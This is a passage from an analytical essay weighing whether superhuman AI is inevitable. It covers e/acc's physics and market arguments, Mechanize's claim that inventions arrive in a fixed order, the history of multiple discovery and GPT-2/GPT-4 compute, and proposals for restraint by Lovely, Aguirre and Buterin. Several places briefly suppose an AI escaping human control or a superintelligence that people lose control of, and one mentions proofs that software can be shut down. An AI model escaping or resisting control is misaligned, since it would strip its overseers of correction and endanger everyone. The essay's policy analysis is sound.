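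The step from molecules to civilisations is even weaker. *Origins of Life* (2017) points out that physicists typically apply fluctuation theorems to microscopic processes. Far from equilibrium, the theorems also depend on the probabilities of events too rare to observe. Economies depend on a constant flow of energy, and *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) counts them among the systems far from equilibrium, but no theory of such systems is as universal as classical equilibrium thermodynamics. Markets also reward profit, which isn't the same as using energy. People buy LED bulbs because the bulbs use less energy, although cheaper light may lead them to leave more lamps on.

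Even if physics did favour civilisations that use more energy, it would not favour AGI in particular, since steelworks and data centres full of narrow AI tools also use a lot of energy. Verdon adds that nobody need worry about highly intelligent machines without consciousness, since evolution would put them at a disadvantage, but he doesn't explain how consciousness would help them capture energy. The argument also doesn't establish when AGI would arrive, because the second law of thermodynamics does not in general determine how fast a system approaches equilibrium. The founders of the start-up Mechanize have a separate argument about the order in which inventions arrive.

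Verdon also needs a reason to think that what physics favours is good. He writes of following the "will of the universe", and in a post quoted in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) he told AI developers, "We're building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us." A reader of his notes replied with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants the nutrients in her body back. The objection is fair, because a tendency in nature is not in itself a reason to help it along. Verdon could say that he values life, intelligence and growth, as many people do, but then the thermodynamics would add nothing to his case. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) comes close to this position, endorsing the movement's aims but suggesting that explaining life and consciousness will probably take new physics.

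### What regulators cannot know

The argument from markets doesn't depend on the one from physics and is much better. Andreessen takes it from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that no central planner can gather the knowledge scattered among buyers and sellers. Verdon puts it in terms of control engineering, arguing that regulators see only part of a complex, chaotic system and that their information degrades as it passes up the hierarchy. Even with total surveillance, they would have to rely on models simple enough for people to understand. And if the people at the top are corrupt or mistaken, nothing below them corrects the error.

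Verdon supports this with his version of a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, in which a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Suppose half the companies in an industry grow by 10 per cent a year and the other half, equal in size, do not grow at all. Average growth is 5 per cent. A year later the growing companies make up more than half the industry, so the average has risen to about 5.2 per cent. If every company had grown by 5 per cent, none would have gained share from the others and the average would have stayed the same. Verdon concludes that regulation slows progress by making companies more alike.

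Fisher's theorem concerns inherited differences in fitness, which means success in reproducing and need not benefit anyone else. Variation also helps viruses adapt. A company can likewise grow by harming other people, and under the theorem that growth would count as progress.

The argument is stronger without Fisher. When nobody knows which approach is best, letting many people try different ones usually works better than choosing one in advance. A company's bad decision mainly hurts that company, and others can learn from it, whereas a bad rule applies to everyone and may leave nobody doing things differently to reveal the mistake. Verdon gives the example of Covid, when China adopted one policy for the whole country while American states tried different ones and, he believes, found a better balance sooner.

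But people can learn by trial and error only if they survive the errors. When one American state chose badly, the other forty-nine survived, but an AI that escaped human control might destroy them all. Verdon concedes that more variance brings "more potential for downside". He can accept this because he puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero", as quoted in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. That is a very confident forecast about a complex system, and he thinks regulators cannot make such forecasts.

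Hayek's argument also applies better to planning than to prohibition. A planner who wants to direct an industry has to know what everyone needs, but a government can limit the size of AI training runs without knowing the best use for each chip. A badly set limit may lose benefits nobody foresaw, but that doesn't make it impossible to enforce. Andreessen complains that the precautionary principle, the idea that a new technology should wait until its makers have shown it to be safe, "effectively outlawed" nuclear fission. If he is right, ill-informed regulators can stop a valuable technology. That would be a reason to avoid regulation, but it doesn't support the claim that regulation is futile.

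### Campaigning for the inevitable

Lovely asked why anyone would campaign for something that is going to happen anyway. The founders did so because, as their own conversation shows, they were afraid it might not happen. Verdon said a culture hostile to technology could keep humanity from ever reaching the stars. Bayeslord was alarmed by a 2019 paper in which, as he read it, the philosopher Nick Bostrom recommended worldwide surveillance and a world government to keep civilisation safe. Andreessen thought the main problem since the 1970s had been too little change. If they had believed that nobody could stop technocapital, they would have had no reason to worry about any of this.

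Andreessen's manifesto is hardly determinist. He defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", meant to ensure that progress keeps feeding on itself, and he approvingly quotes the physicist David Deutsch's line that "the future is open, not predetermined". In Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, the former technology executive Mike Brock accuses the movement of telling people to accept a predetermined path. The charge fits Land well and Verdon's talk of the universe's will fairly well, but Andreessen is closer to Brock on this point than Brock acknowledges. They disagree mainly about whether voters or markets should choose the path.

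If superhuman AI is bound to come, accelerationists need a reason to campaign for it. Their best answer is that people can still affect when it comes and who controls it, just as someone who is sure that a railway will reach a town can still lobby over the date and the owner. Andreessen believes that delaying AI causes deaths it could have prevented, and that democracies with weak technology lose to autocracies. Verdon worries about a few institutions controlling AI and favours spreading it widely.

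But this answer contradicts most of the claim that resistance is futile. If a campaign can bring superhuman AI forward by ten years, an opposing campaign can presumably push it back by ten, and people could use those years for safety research or to negotiate a treaty. A campaign for acceleration can even cause delay. The columnist Ezra Klein, quoted in Fortune, called this style of futurism "accelerationist in affect but decelerationist in practice", because contempt for the rest of society turns people against growth. The New Atlantis reports that the musician Grimes similarly warned e/acc's founders that they were frightening people into demanding regulation.

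Land avoids the contradiction by not campaigning. He calls accelerationism "simply the self-awareness of capitalism", and in his view capitalism does not need supporters. His position is consistent, but his evidence is that the process has been speeding up for a long time, and something may still slow it.

### The movement in 2026

Andreessen's firm still promotes his manifesto, and on January 1, 2026, it reissued a podcast in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss the document. Andreessen was also among the influential Silicon Valley figures who switched their support to the Republicans, objecting to what he saw as a Democratic government's attempt to dictate to the industry.

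Land has become better known. il Giornale's *Illuminismo oscuro* (2026) reports that early that year he met Curtis Yarvin, a writer who wants to replace democracy, at a gathering of posthumanists in San Francisco. Its organiser, Wolf Tivy, a former magazine editor, later advertised a lecture on "the problem of humanity" by promising to declare war on the human race. Lê finds that people from the broadcaster Tucker Carlson to technology entrepreneurs have borrowed from Land, often in distorted form, and that his ideas differ radically from current accelerationism. Andreessen expects the machine to make people rich, whereas Land expects it to dispense with them.

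## The argument that inventions arrive in a fixed order

Verdon tried to derive the future of AI from physics, but Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) derive it mostly from the history of invention. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that makes training data and simulated workplaces for AI systems. In *The future of AI is already written*, they compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, rather than a ship's captain who can choose a destination. People can put barriers in the stream's way, but the water will still reach the bottom. They expect people to invent much the same things, in much the same order and by much the same methods, whatever anyone decides now.

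Their argument has five premises:

1. Inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses, so technologies form a "tech tree" that people discover rather than design.
2. Several people often make the same invention independently, soon after it becomes possible.
3. Isolated societies arrive at the same basic technologies.
4. Societies can give up a technology only when a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price.
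5. AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them.

They conclude that AI able to do virtually every job will certainly come, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to build it. They think people should be glad, because full automation would bring abundance and medical cures, and they close by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. They therefore claim both that the technology will eventually arrive and that its form is fixed. Their claim that resistance is futile is more moderate than their title suggests, since they accept that regulation may delay a technology and deny only that humanity can forgo it forever.

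Almost no one disputes the first premise, but it determines less of the order than it seems to. Someone who can grind lenses can make either a microscope or a telescope next. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago argues that societies at the same level of technology can choose what to work on next. He thinks they can develop defences against cyberattacks before new ways of attacking, just as people can make bigger shields without first making bigger arrows. He named Mechanize's view after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born. Drago has a commercial interest in the question too, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that each serve one person.

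### Multiple discovery

Many famous cases support the second premise. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium, by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through the solution. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On February 14, 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both went to the patent office with nearly identical telephone designs. (Roughly) Daily (2025) recounts that the resulting legal dispute cost millions of dollars and lasted until 1879.

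*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 such cases, which according to Kelly (2010) date from between 1420 and 1901. Five men had a claim to the steamboat and at least six to the electric railway. Given railways and electric motors, Ogburn and Thomas asked, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?" They gave a qualified yes, arguing that an invention is inevitable if its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any one inventor, but that nobody can know it in advance. That last point should make Mechanize's founders more cautious, because they are predicting a technology that does not yet exist.

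In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further, proposing that all discoveries are "in principle multiples" and that those made only once are the ones that need a special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives his example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again. The legal scholar Mark Lemley reached a similar view from the history of patents. *Forget Edison* quotes his conclusion that simultaneous invention and incremental improvement are how innovation works, "even for radical inventions".

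Barnett and his fellow Mechanize founders quote Merton's 1961 hypothesis, but they leave out a condition that Merton (1963) included in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. He wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and when enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. The founders rely on the first condition and omit the second. Governments, universities and investors have considerable influence over which problems researchers pay attention to.

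The telephone illustrates both conditions. Kelly points out in *Progression of the Inevitable*, an earlier statement of his thesis, that at least three people besides Gray had made working telephones years before Bell got his patent. He infers that the world would have had telephones without Bell, and he is surely right. But the history is also evidence that a working invention can exist for years before anyone takes it seriously. Gray's own patent attorney thought the telephone "was not worth serious attention".

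Most of these inventors were also less independent than the lists imply. *Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999) distinguishes multiple discoveries, which scientists make within a community that constantly exchanges ideas, from parallel discoveries, which people make independently. Hall and Héroult did not know of each other's work, but they could read the same chemistry. Their shared success therefore does not show that someone without that knowledge would have found the same process.

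### How often two people find the same thing

A list of simultaneous discoveries can't show how common they are, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that count both. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 per cent said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened on their current project. If they were on average halfway through, that suggests a risk of about 2.5 per cent per project. Structural biologists send almost every protein model to a shared database before they publish it. In that database, 2.9 per cent of proteins involved more than one independent discovery. At the American patent office, the figure was about 0.02 per cent.

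Clancy uses these numbers to estimate how long an idea would go unpublished if its discoverer dropped it. If there is a 2 to 3 per cent chance each year that someone else will publish an ordinary discovery, the probability that nobody has done so after twenty years is between 0.97²⁰ and 0.98²⁰, or 54 to 67 per cent. The estimate is crude, since the yearly chance could rise as researchers learn more about related topics, or fall as they move on to other things.

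Wars provide a better test, because they cut scientists off from each other's work. After the First World War began, the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent. The subjects of the two sides' papers then grew less alike each year until the war ended. If the order of discovery were fixed in detail, both sides should have kept working on much the same things. The Cold War had a similar effect on mathematics. One problem had stumped Persi Diaconis of Harvard for twenty years, and nobody he asked in America could solve it. When the Iron Curtain fell, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

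Important ideas are less likely to be missed, because more scientists work on the problems they expect to matter. The most popular group of proteins in the database attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. If an important idea has a 10 per cent chance of discovery each year, there is a 12 per cent chance that nobody finds it within twenty years. Clancy concludes that the central ideas in human knowledge were likely to be found by someone, but that many of the more specialised ones could have been missed. He thinks the ideas most easily missed are those whose importance people recognise only after the discovery.

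Superhuman AI is among the most sought-after inventions in history, so one laboratory's refusal to build it is very unlikely to prevent it from being built. But Mechanize's founders claim that technologies arrive in roughly the same order and the same way, which covers smaller variations as well as major inventions. Clancy's evidence counts against their claim about the smaller variations.

### The wheel in Mesoamerica

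The argument from isolated societies avoids the problem that inventors may have learned from the same textbooks. When Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from the Spanish for over 10,000 years. Yet they had irrigation, cities on rectangular grids, a concept of zero, currency, tax officials and a professional army. Barnett and colleagues add that distant civilisations independently invented metallurgy, writing and the wheel. They compare this to evolution, which produced very similar eyes in vertebrates and in cephalopods such as the octopus, and infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

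Drago's best counterexample, the wheel, comes from their own list. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but had no carts or potter's wheels. The Maya built a nearly straight road more than sixty miles long but never ran a wagon along it. Some historians blame the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals instead of harnessing them to carts.

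His example refutes a fixed order, since the Maya lacked the carts the Spanish had but used a more accurate calendar. It is weaker evidence against the claim that societies eventually adopt whatever gives them a large advantage. Llamas lived in the Andes, not in Mexico, and a wheelbarrow may not be much better than a porter on a steep path, so Mechanize's founders could answer that wheels weren't very useful there. They would then have to accept that the order of inventions depends on local circumstances, such as which animals people keep.

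Drago also cites techniques that people lost. The Greeks built a geared machine for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. By his account, Roman concrete disappeared for nearly two thousand years. These cases are strong evidence against the claim that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites are in place. They are weaker evidence that a technology can stay lost, because people eventually built complex geared machines again and, as Drago acknowledges, now have far better building technology. A technique that thousands of engineers in several countries know is also much harder to lose.

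The resemblance between the Aztecs and the Spanish is also weak evidence about timing. In 1519 only the Spanish had ocean-going ships and guns. A lag of several centuries is short compared with 10,000 years of separate development, but it is very long for policymakers. Spain then conquered the Aztecs, which fits Dafoe's account of competition.

Other critics of the essay emphasise how much can depend on one person. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm, and so may have prevented a nuclear war. A war would have set computing back, but Petrov's decision did not change the order in which people invent things, and Mechanize's founders could treat a war as one more obstacle to progress. A stronger objection is that even someone who is sure full automation is coming has good reason to care how it comes. India and Canada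 both became independent of Britain, but Canada did so gradually and peacefully, while hundreds of thousands of people died in the partition of India.

### Substitutes and full automation

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that societies have restrained some technologies, and they explain this by the availability of substitutes. They argue that societies could restrain nuclear power because other fuels can replace it, but not nuclear weapons, because nothing could replace them. They don't count the absence of human cloning as evidence against their argument because they think cloning would take too long to bring benefits.

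Drago objects that Mechanize's founders narrow their thesis in a way that makes it impossible to refute. They start by arguing that technologies emerge almost spontaneously, but end up claiming this only for technologies that offer a quick and overwhelming advantage. If nobody builds something, they can always say its advantage wasn't decisive.

He is half right. People could test the narrower claim if they agreed beforehand on what counts as a decisive advantage. A usable standard is that no comparable substitute is available at a comparable price. But nobody can test the claim that restraint "will only delay the inevitable", because it has no deadline, so a determinist can call a ban of any length a delay.

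If assistive AI is nearly as good as AI that replaces workers, then by Mechanize's own rule societies could do without the kind that replaces them. The argument for a fixed form therefore depends on the premise that assistive AI falls well short. Barnett and colleagues defend this premise with the example of cleaning a room. One could give a cleaner a vacuum or a robotic arm, or build a robot that does the whole job. However good the cleaner's tools are, every room still needs a person in it, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Barnett and colleagues think the same applies to virtually every job, although they accept that in the short run AI will mostly assist people because its abilities are limited.

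This works well for cleaning, where the customer wants a clean room and doesn't much care who cleans it. It works less well where the customer is partly paying for a human, or where the law requires a person to be responsible for the result. Governments can also change which approach is cheaper, for instance through taxes.

Drago thinks assistive tools could stay competitive by improving faster. They have many more potential customers than full automation does, so their makers would get feedback sooner and could cut costs as they sold more. He would add superhuman tools for narrow fields, like AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He admits he can't guarantee that any of this will work, and he thinks the opportunity may not last, because once machines have replaced enough people, those people will have less money to spend on tools.

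Current AI is consistent with either view. In November 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported how six models did on real tasks from its own work. None of the six, which included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Mechanize's founders expected a period in which AI falls short of replacing people, so the result doesn't refute them. Results from one employer's tasks also can't show which kind of AI will win in the long run.

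Barnett himself has given governments a reason to interfere with that competition. Drago quotes an article from earlier in 2025 in which Barnett guessed that wages had a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Mechanize's founders expect redistribution, investments and charity to keep people well off anyway, but a government that took those odds seriously might not want to rely on that. Going from "more competitive" to "inevitable" requires assuming that no government will successfully intervene.

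### When GPT-2 and GPT-4 became possible

Barnett and colleagues also test their theory on AI. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 just two years later. Lovely's example in The Guardian suggests the opposite, since the computing power for GPT-2 existed more than a decade before OpenAI trained the model. Both claims are roughly correct, but they rely on different meanings of "available".

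The pseudonymous blogger dynomight worked this out for GPT-2, assuming that training it took 10²¹ calculations (estimates range from about 2 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹). By November 2005 BlueGene/L, a supercomputer at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, could do 2.8 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, enough to finish in about 41 days. Training runs never use a machine at full speed, but even at a quarter of it the job would have taken less than six months. Lovely is therefore right about the hardware, assuming the laboratory would have lent out its $290 million machine.

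GPT-2 also uses the transformer, a design that Google researchers did not publish until 2017. A reader of dynomight's post doubted that there was enough text in 2005 to train the model. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from more than eight million documents, which it found through Reddit, a website that began only in 2005. A determinist could therefore argue that GPT-2 arrived promptly, two years after its last prerequisite, the transformer.

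Dynomight answers this with a thought experiment. Civilisation collapses, and a thousand years later people regain the technology of 2005. They remember only that 10²¹ calculations are enough to train a useful model on huge amounts of text. Dynomight thinks they would build one sooner than people did the first time, because they would know that the missing ideas were worth looking for. This is speculative but plausible, and it suggests that researchers in 2005 mainly lacked a reason to try.

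The length of GPT-4's delay depends on how much money one assumes somebody would spend. A year before they and Barnett published the Mechanize essay, Erdil and Besiroglu (2024), in *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, calculated the largest training run that the graphics chips of 2012 could have supported. It came to 10²⁶ calculations in three months, enough for GPT-4, and would have taken 16 million chips at about $300 each, or around $5 billion. The chips that OpenAI used cost about $400 million. If spending is unlimited, then, GPT-4 came ten years after it became possible rather than two.

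The date of 2020 is reasonable for a company with a more ordinary budget. The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs* puts GPT-4's training at between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ calculations. Epoch AI estimates that all the Nvidia AI chips in use at the end of 2020 could do about 1.4 × 10²⁰ calculations a second, or roughly 10²⁷ in three months at full speed. Training GPT-4 in that time would have needed 1 to 10 per cent of those chips, compared with 10 to 100 per cent of the chips in use in the second quarter of 2018. Real training runs are less efficient and need a larger share, so it is hard to see how a single company could have trained GPT-4 much before 2020.

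The delay was thus long while nobody knew that language models would repay a huge investment, and short once OpenAI had good evidence that they would. Dynomight compares the later period to the Moon landing. In 1961 American engineers already understood the physics well enough to justify a vast programme, whereas language model researchers in 2000 had no idea what a good model would cost or whether it was possible. This fits Merton's condition about attention. Developers now have strong evidence that more computing power produces better models, and investors are paying for it, so another delay as long as the one before GPT-2 would probably have to be deliberate.

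### If one team stops, and if every team slows down

Multiple discovery supports the familiar argument that if one developer doesn't build something, someone else will. A simple calculation shows that this doesn't mean nothing can be done, although people often treat it as if it did.

Suppose five independent teams are trying to build the same system, and each succeeds at a constant rate of 10 per cent a year. The rates add up to 0.5 a year, so the average wait for the first success is 1/0.5, or 2 years. If one team withdraws, the average wait is 1/0.4, or 2.5 years. If instead a rule cuts every team's rate from 10 to 1 per cent a year, the combined rate is 0.05 and the average wait is 20 years. The last column of the table gives the probability that at least one team succeeds within t years, which is 1 − exp(−rt) at a combined rate r.

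| | Combined yearly rate | Average wait | Chance of success within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five teams continue | 0.50 | 2 years | 99% |
| One team withdraws | 0.40 | 2.5 years | 98% |
| A rule cuts every team's rate to a tenth | 0.05 | 20 years | 39% |
| The same rule, but one team ignores it | 0.14 | 7 years | 75% |

A team that withdraws alone gives the world six more months, and its staff may reasonably wonder whether the sacrifice was worth it. Barnett and colleagues offer only a choice between hastening automation and letting others do it, and leave out a rule that binds everyone. Rivals make one team's restraint nearly useless, but they don't have that effect on a common rule. Enforcement still matters, because a single team that ignores the rule cuts the average wait from 20 years to 7. The calculation also can't show that any real rule would slow teams down so much.

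Teams are rarely equal, so some individual refusals matter more than others. Drago argues that AI depends on very few people, and recounts that Meta offered one researcher $1 billion and reportedly had to raise the offer to $1.5 billion before he accepted. Suppose the leading team has a yearly rate of 30 per cent and the other four have 5 per cent each. The average wait is still 2 years, but it rises to 5 if the leader withdraws.

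Mechanize's founders have a better objection to the example: success gets easier as computing becomes cheaper. If each team's rate stays constant, the rule increases the time until success is more likely than not from 1.4 years to nearly 14. If every team's rate doubles every two years, the rule increases it only from about 1.1 years to 5, and regulators would have to keep tightening the rule to get the longer delay. Even without tightening, the rule adds about four years, twice the gap between GPT-4 becoming affordable and OpenAI training it.

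## The argument that technology is shaped by human choice

Garrison Lovely rejects the picture of a stream that reaches the valley whatever people put in its way. His July 2025 essay in The Guardian contains an argument in five steps:

1. People build technologies by making decisions, and those decisions respond to forces such as profit, fear and rivalry.
2. People can change those forces.
3. They have done so before, even with valuable technologies.
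4. AGI should be easier to restrain than many of those technologies, because nobody depends on it yet and building it takes enormous supercomputers.
5. Even if someone builds AGI eventually, the date matters.

Mechanize's founders could accept the first step of the argument. They know that engineers and investors make decisions, and claim only that these people will keep deciding the same way. The first step counts against Land, who treats capitalism as a process that runs on its own, but it doesn't show how easily anyone can change the forces behind people's decisions.

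Lovely supports the third step with a long list of cases of restraint, from recombinant DNA experiments to nuclear power. One case concerns whether a technology gets invented at all. He quotes the historian Philip Zelikow, who thinks it unclear when "or possibly even if" anyone would have built an atomic bomb had the United States not done so during the Second World War. Doubt about the timing is reasonable, but doubt about whether anyone would have built a bomb is less convincing, because British scientists had concluded by 1941, before the Manhattan Project began, that one was feasible.

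For the fourth step, Lovely compares AGI with fossil fuels, which he says supply 82 per cent of the world's energy. Campaigners have still closed coal plants, and nobody depends on AGI for heating. The comparison is fair, but it weakens as businesses reorganise around more capable AI. Coal also had replacements in gas, wind and solar power, and Mechanize's founders accept that societies can give up a technology when a good substitute exists. Lovely could answer that AGI has substitutes too, since he would let people keep using today's systems and developing specialist AI for medicine and other fields.

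The fifth step is the most secure, and most policies depend only on it. A government can decide whether to limit AI this decade without knowing whether someone will build AGI in the year 3000.

Lovely concludes that the public should decide, and polls suggest the public is on his side. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64 per cent of American adults wanted an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until someone proves it safe. Only 5 per cent wanted developers to go as fast as possible. However, Lovely goes too far when he writes that people who call AGI inevitable are really saying the popular will shouldn't matter, because someone can predict an outcome and regret it, as many climate scientists do.

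### Choosing a direction

Many people who think it is too late to refuse AI still think its direction is open. A Hoover Institution essay calls the contest between humans and machines misleading and names Lovely as one of its prophets. The essay accepts that AI is widely used but argues that its meaning will come from the uses people design. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, likewise argued on a Carnegie Council podcast that technology reflects decisions about what to build and who benefits.

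The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson develop this view in *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that new technology does not automatically make most people better off. They mainly dispute the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that more productive firms will want more workers and so bid up wages. Demand for workers depends on how much one more worker would add to a firm's output, which can stay flat or fall while average output per worker rises. If machines let a warehouse ship as many parcels with half the staff, output per worker doubles, but the owner has no new reason to hire anyone. Machines that give people new tasks do create such a reason. Acemoglu and Johnson think firms could develop more of either kind of machine, and that people with power and a persuasive vision usually make that choice for everyone else.

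Acemoglu and Johnson use the story of Ferdinand de Lesseps as a warning about following a confident visionary. After building the Suez Canal, he persuaded investors to pay for another through Panama. He insisted on a canal at sea level, without locks, because that had worked at Suez. Some 22,000 people died and the company collapsed. A determinist could point out that ships go through Panama today, because American engineers finished a canal there in 1914, though they built it with locks. In this case, different choices could have changed the canal's form, date and death toll much more easily than they could have prevented one from ever being built.

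Acemoglu had already applied the argument to AI in *How AI Fails Us*, written with Siddarth and others. They criticise "actually existing AI", their term for the vision they find in the leading laboratories. It measures progress by competition with humans, and it values autonomy, so a system counts as more intelligent the less help it needs from people. These two commitments lead to a third, centralisation, because a laboratory that wants the intelligence to be inside the machine will put its money there and employ few people. Their extreme case is Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, which had about 150 employees. By their rough estimate, each employee directed about as much capital as a planner at the Soviet Union's state planning agency did in 1975. Verdon and Andreessen use Hayek's criticism of central planning against regulators, but here it applies to an AI company.

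Siddarth and colleagues also argue that human-level performance is a poor target. A machine far worse than people at a task doesn't displace anyone. Where machines are already far better, as in predicting the shapes of proteins, further improvement gives scientists something they could never have produced themselves. But when a machine is about as good as a person, an employer can replace workers with it to save a little money, so workers lose a lot while society gains little. Developers who aim for human-level performance are therefore concentrating on the range where improvement does the most harm for the least benefit.

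"We are not locked into this trajectory," Siddarth and colleagues wrote in 2021, pointing to personal computers, the internet and Wikipedia as products of a different vision. These are good evidence that computing can develop in more than one way. But they also argued that autonomous AI was unproductive, and that claim has held up poorly. If autonomous AI had kept disappointing its buyers, governments would have had little need to intervene. Now that AI agents do a good deal of useful work on their own, anyone who prefers the other kind of AI has to explain who will pay for it, or who will restrain the autonomous kind.

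*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023; revised 2025) proposes restraining superhuman AI by law. Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, sees the danger in systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and would keep developing "Tool AI" that lacks the full combination. His proposed measures include tracking the computing power that AI developers use, capping it through law and hardware, and making developers of the riskiest systems strictly liable for harm.

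In the closing chapter, *The choice before us*, Aguirre argues that stopping near the human level keeps a choice open. People can still go further later if they get strong guarantees of safety and agree to it after a global discussion, but they can't go back once they have lost control of a superintelligence. This is a sound reason to prefer delay when the risks are unclear, provided the limits hold for everyone. However, the argument leaves out the harm of waiting, which for Andreessen includes the deaths of people whom AI might have saved.

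### Changing the order

Someone can expect humanity to invent everything it can and still care a great deal about the order, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom does. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he conjectured that, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some technology could provide, which is close to what Altman wrote in 2017. But Bostrom had already proposed differential technological development in 2002, which means slowing down dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten humanity's survival, and speeding up the ones that protect against them.

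Changing the order in which technologies arrive requires much less control than preventing one altogether. Suppose a dangerous system is ten years away and the safeguard against it is 15 years away, leaving people unprotected for five years. If policy delays the system by three years and brings the safeguard forward by three, the safeguard arrives in year 12 and the system in year 13. These small shifts eliminate the unprotected period without preventing either invention.

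Keep the Future Human describes one safeguard worth developing quickly, which is software written together with a mathematical proof that it has some property, such as that a human can shut it down. Programmers can already do this for quite short programs and simple properties. Aguirre hopes AI will help them prove such things about far larger programs, perhaps even AI systems themselves, though he calls the plan very ambitious.

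Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned Bostrom's idea into a rival to e/acc in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it d/acc, where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wants to speed up inventions that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and tools that let the public check claims online. Buterin shares Verdon's fear of concentrated power, but thinks it matters which technologies people accelerate. By January 2025 he doubted that defence alone would be ready in time. He favoured making people legally liable for harm from AI, and if that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by at least 90 per cent for a year or two.

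Differential development is hard to practice because a technology's effects can surprise its developers. Researchers worked on training language models with human feedback partly to make AI safer, but the same method made chatbots pleasant enough to sell to hundreds of millions of people, which helped start the current race. Anyone choosing which inventions to speed up needs some of the foresight that Verdon says regulators lack. But some cases are easy to judge without understanding the whole economy. For example, filtering viruses out of the air is safer than designing new ones.

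### Who "we" are

Lovely ends his essay with "We can choose otherwise", and Aguirre writes that "humanity must choose". But humanity doesn't make decisions the way a person does. Thousands of drivers who each decide to leave home at eight can cause a traffic jam that none of them wanted and that no single driver could prevent by staying home. AI developers may likewise each decide freely without being able to control the overall result. This is a more serious objection to Lovely than anything in e/acc's physics, and his own essay contains evidence for it. He reports that the leading laboratories skip precautions their own safety teams want, because a company that accepts this "safety tax" falls behind.

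Suppose four AI developers face this trap. Each gains 5 units by racing, but each one that races also creates risks that take 2 units from every developer, including itself. Racing therefore leaves a developer 3 units better off than holding back, whatever the others do. So all four race, and each gains 5 but loses 8, ending up with −3. If all four had held back, each would have had 0.

Now suppose they come to believe that winning is worth only 1, because the winner might be unable to control what it has built, and that a developer left behind by its rivals loses 3. The risks stay the same. The table shows one developer's result in each situation.

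| | The other three hold back | The other three race |
|---|---|---|
| Winning is worth 5: it races | 3 | −3 |
| Winning is worth 5: it holds back | 0 | −6 |
| Winning is worth 1, falling behind costs 3: it races | −1 | −7 |
| Winning is worth 1, falling behind costs 3: it holds back | 0 | −9 |

When winning is worth 5, each developer does better by racing, even if it is sure its rivals will hold back. When winning is worth 1, each developer does best by copying the others, so they will all race if they expect a race and all hold back if they expect restraint.

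Aguirre's proposal depends on moving from the first situation to the second. *How to not build AGI* begins by supposing that the desire to stop is already widespread and powerful. This seems to assume away the difficulty, but Aguirre does explain how the desire might become that strong. People would have to understand that AGI absorbs power instead of granting it. If he is right about AGI and can convince the main developers and governments, they would have much less to gain from building it first, and would need only enough trust to stop together. If they still believe that the winner will dominate the world, calls for restraint won't be enough.

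Rules can help even then. A penalty of 4 for racing would make every developer in the first situation hold back, just as a congestion charge can reduce traffic without anyone controlling individual drivers. Lovely therefore turns to governments, which don't face the companies' financial pressures and can impose the safety tax on all of them at once. The outcome of uncoordinated choices may be predictable, but only for a given set of incentives, which legislatures can change.

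Governments also have rivals, however, and no legislature has authority over them, so Dafoe's account of military and economic competition is hardest to answer here. Lovely admits that states have to worry about disarming alone, and he relies on treaties to address this. Aguirre thinks the limits would need less international cooperation than one might expect. The small number of developers and chip suppliers helps both arguments, because an agreement among a few is easier to reach and check than one among thousands.

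The word "we" also hides differences in power. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, attributes the pursuit of AGI to choices by powerful people at a few companies. Leach, like Acemoglu and Johnson, holds that most people have not failed to coordinate, because nobody consulted them. The public therefore has reason to feel less responsible for the race and more entitled to interfere with it.

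### Promises that become targets

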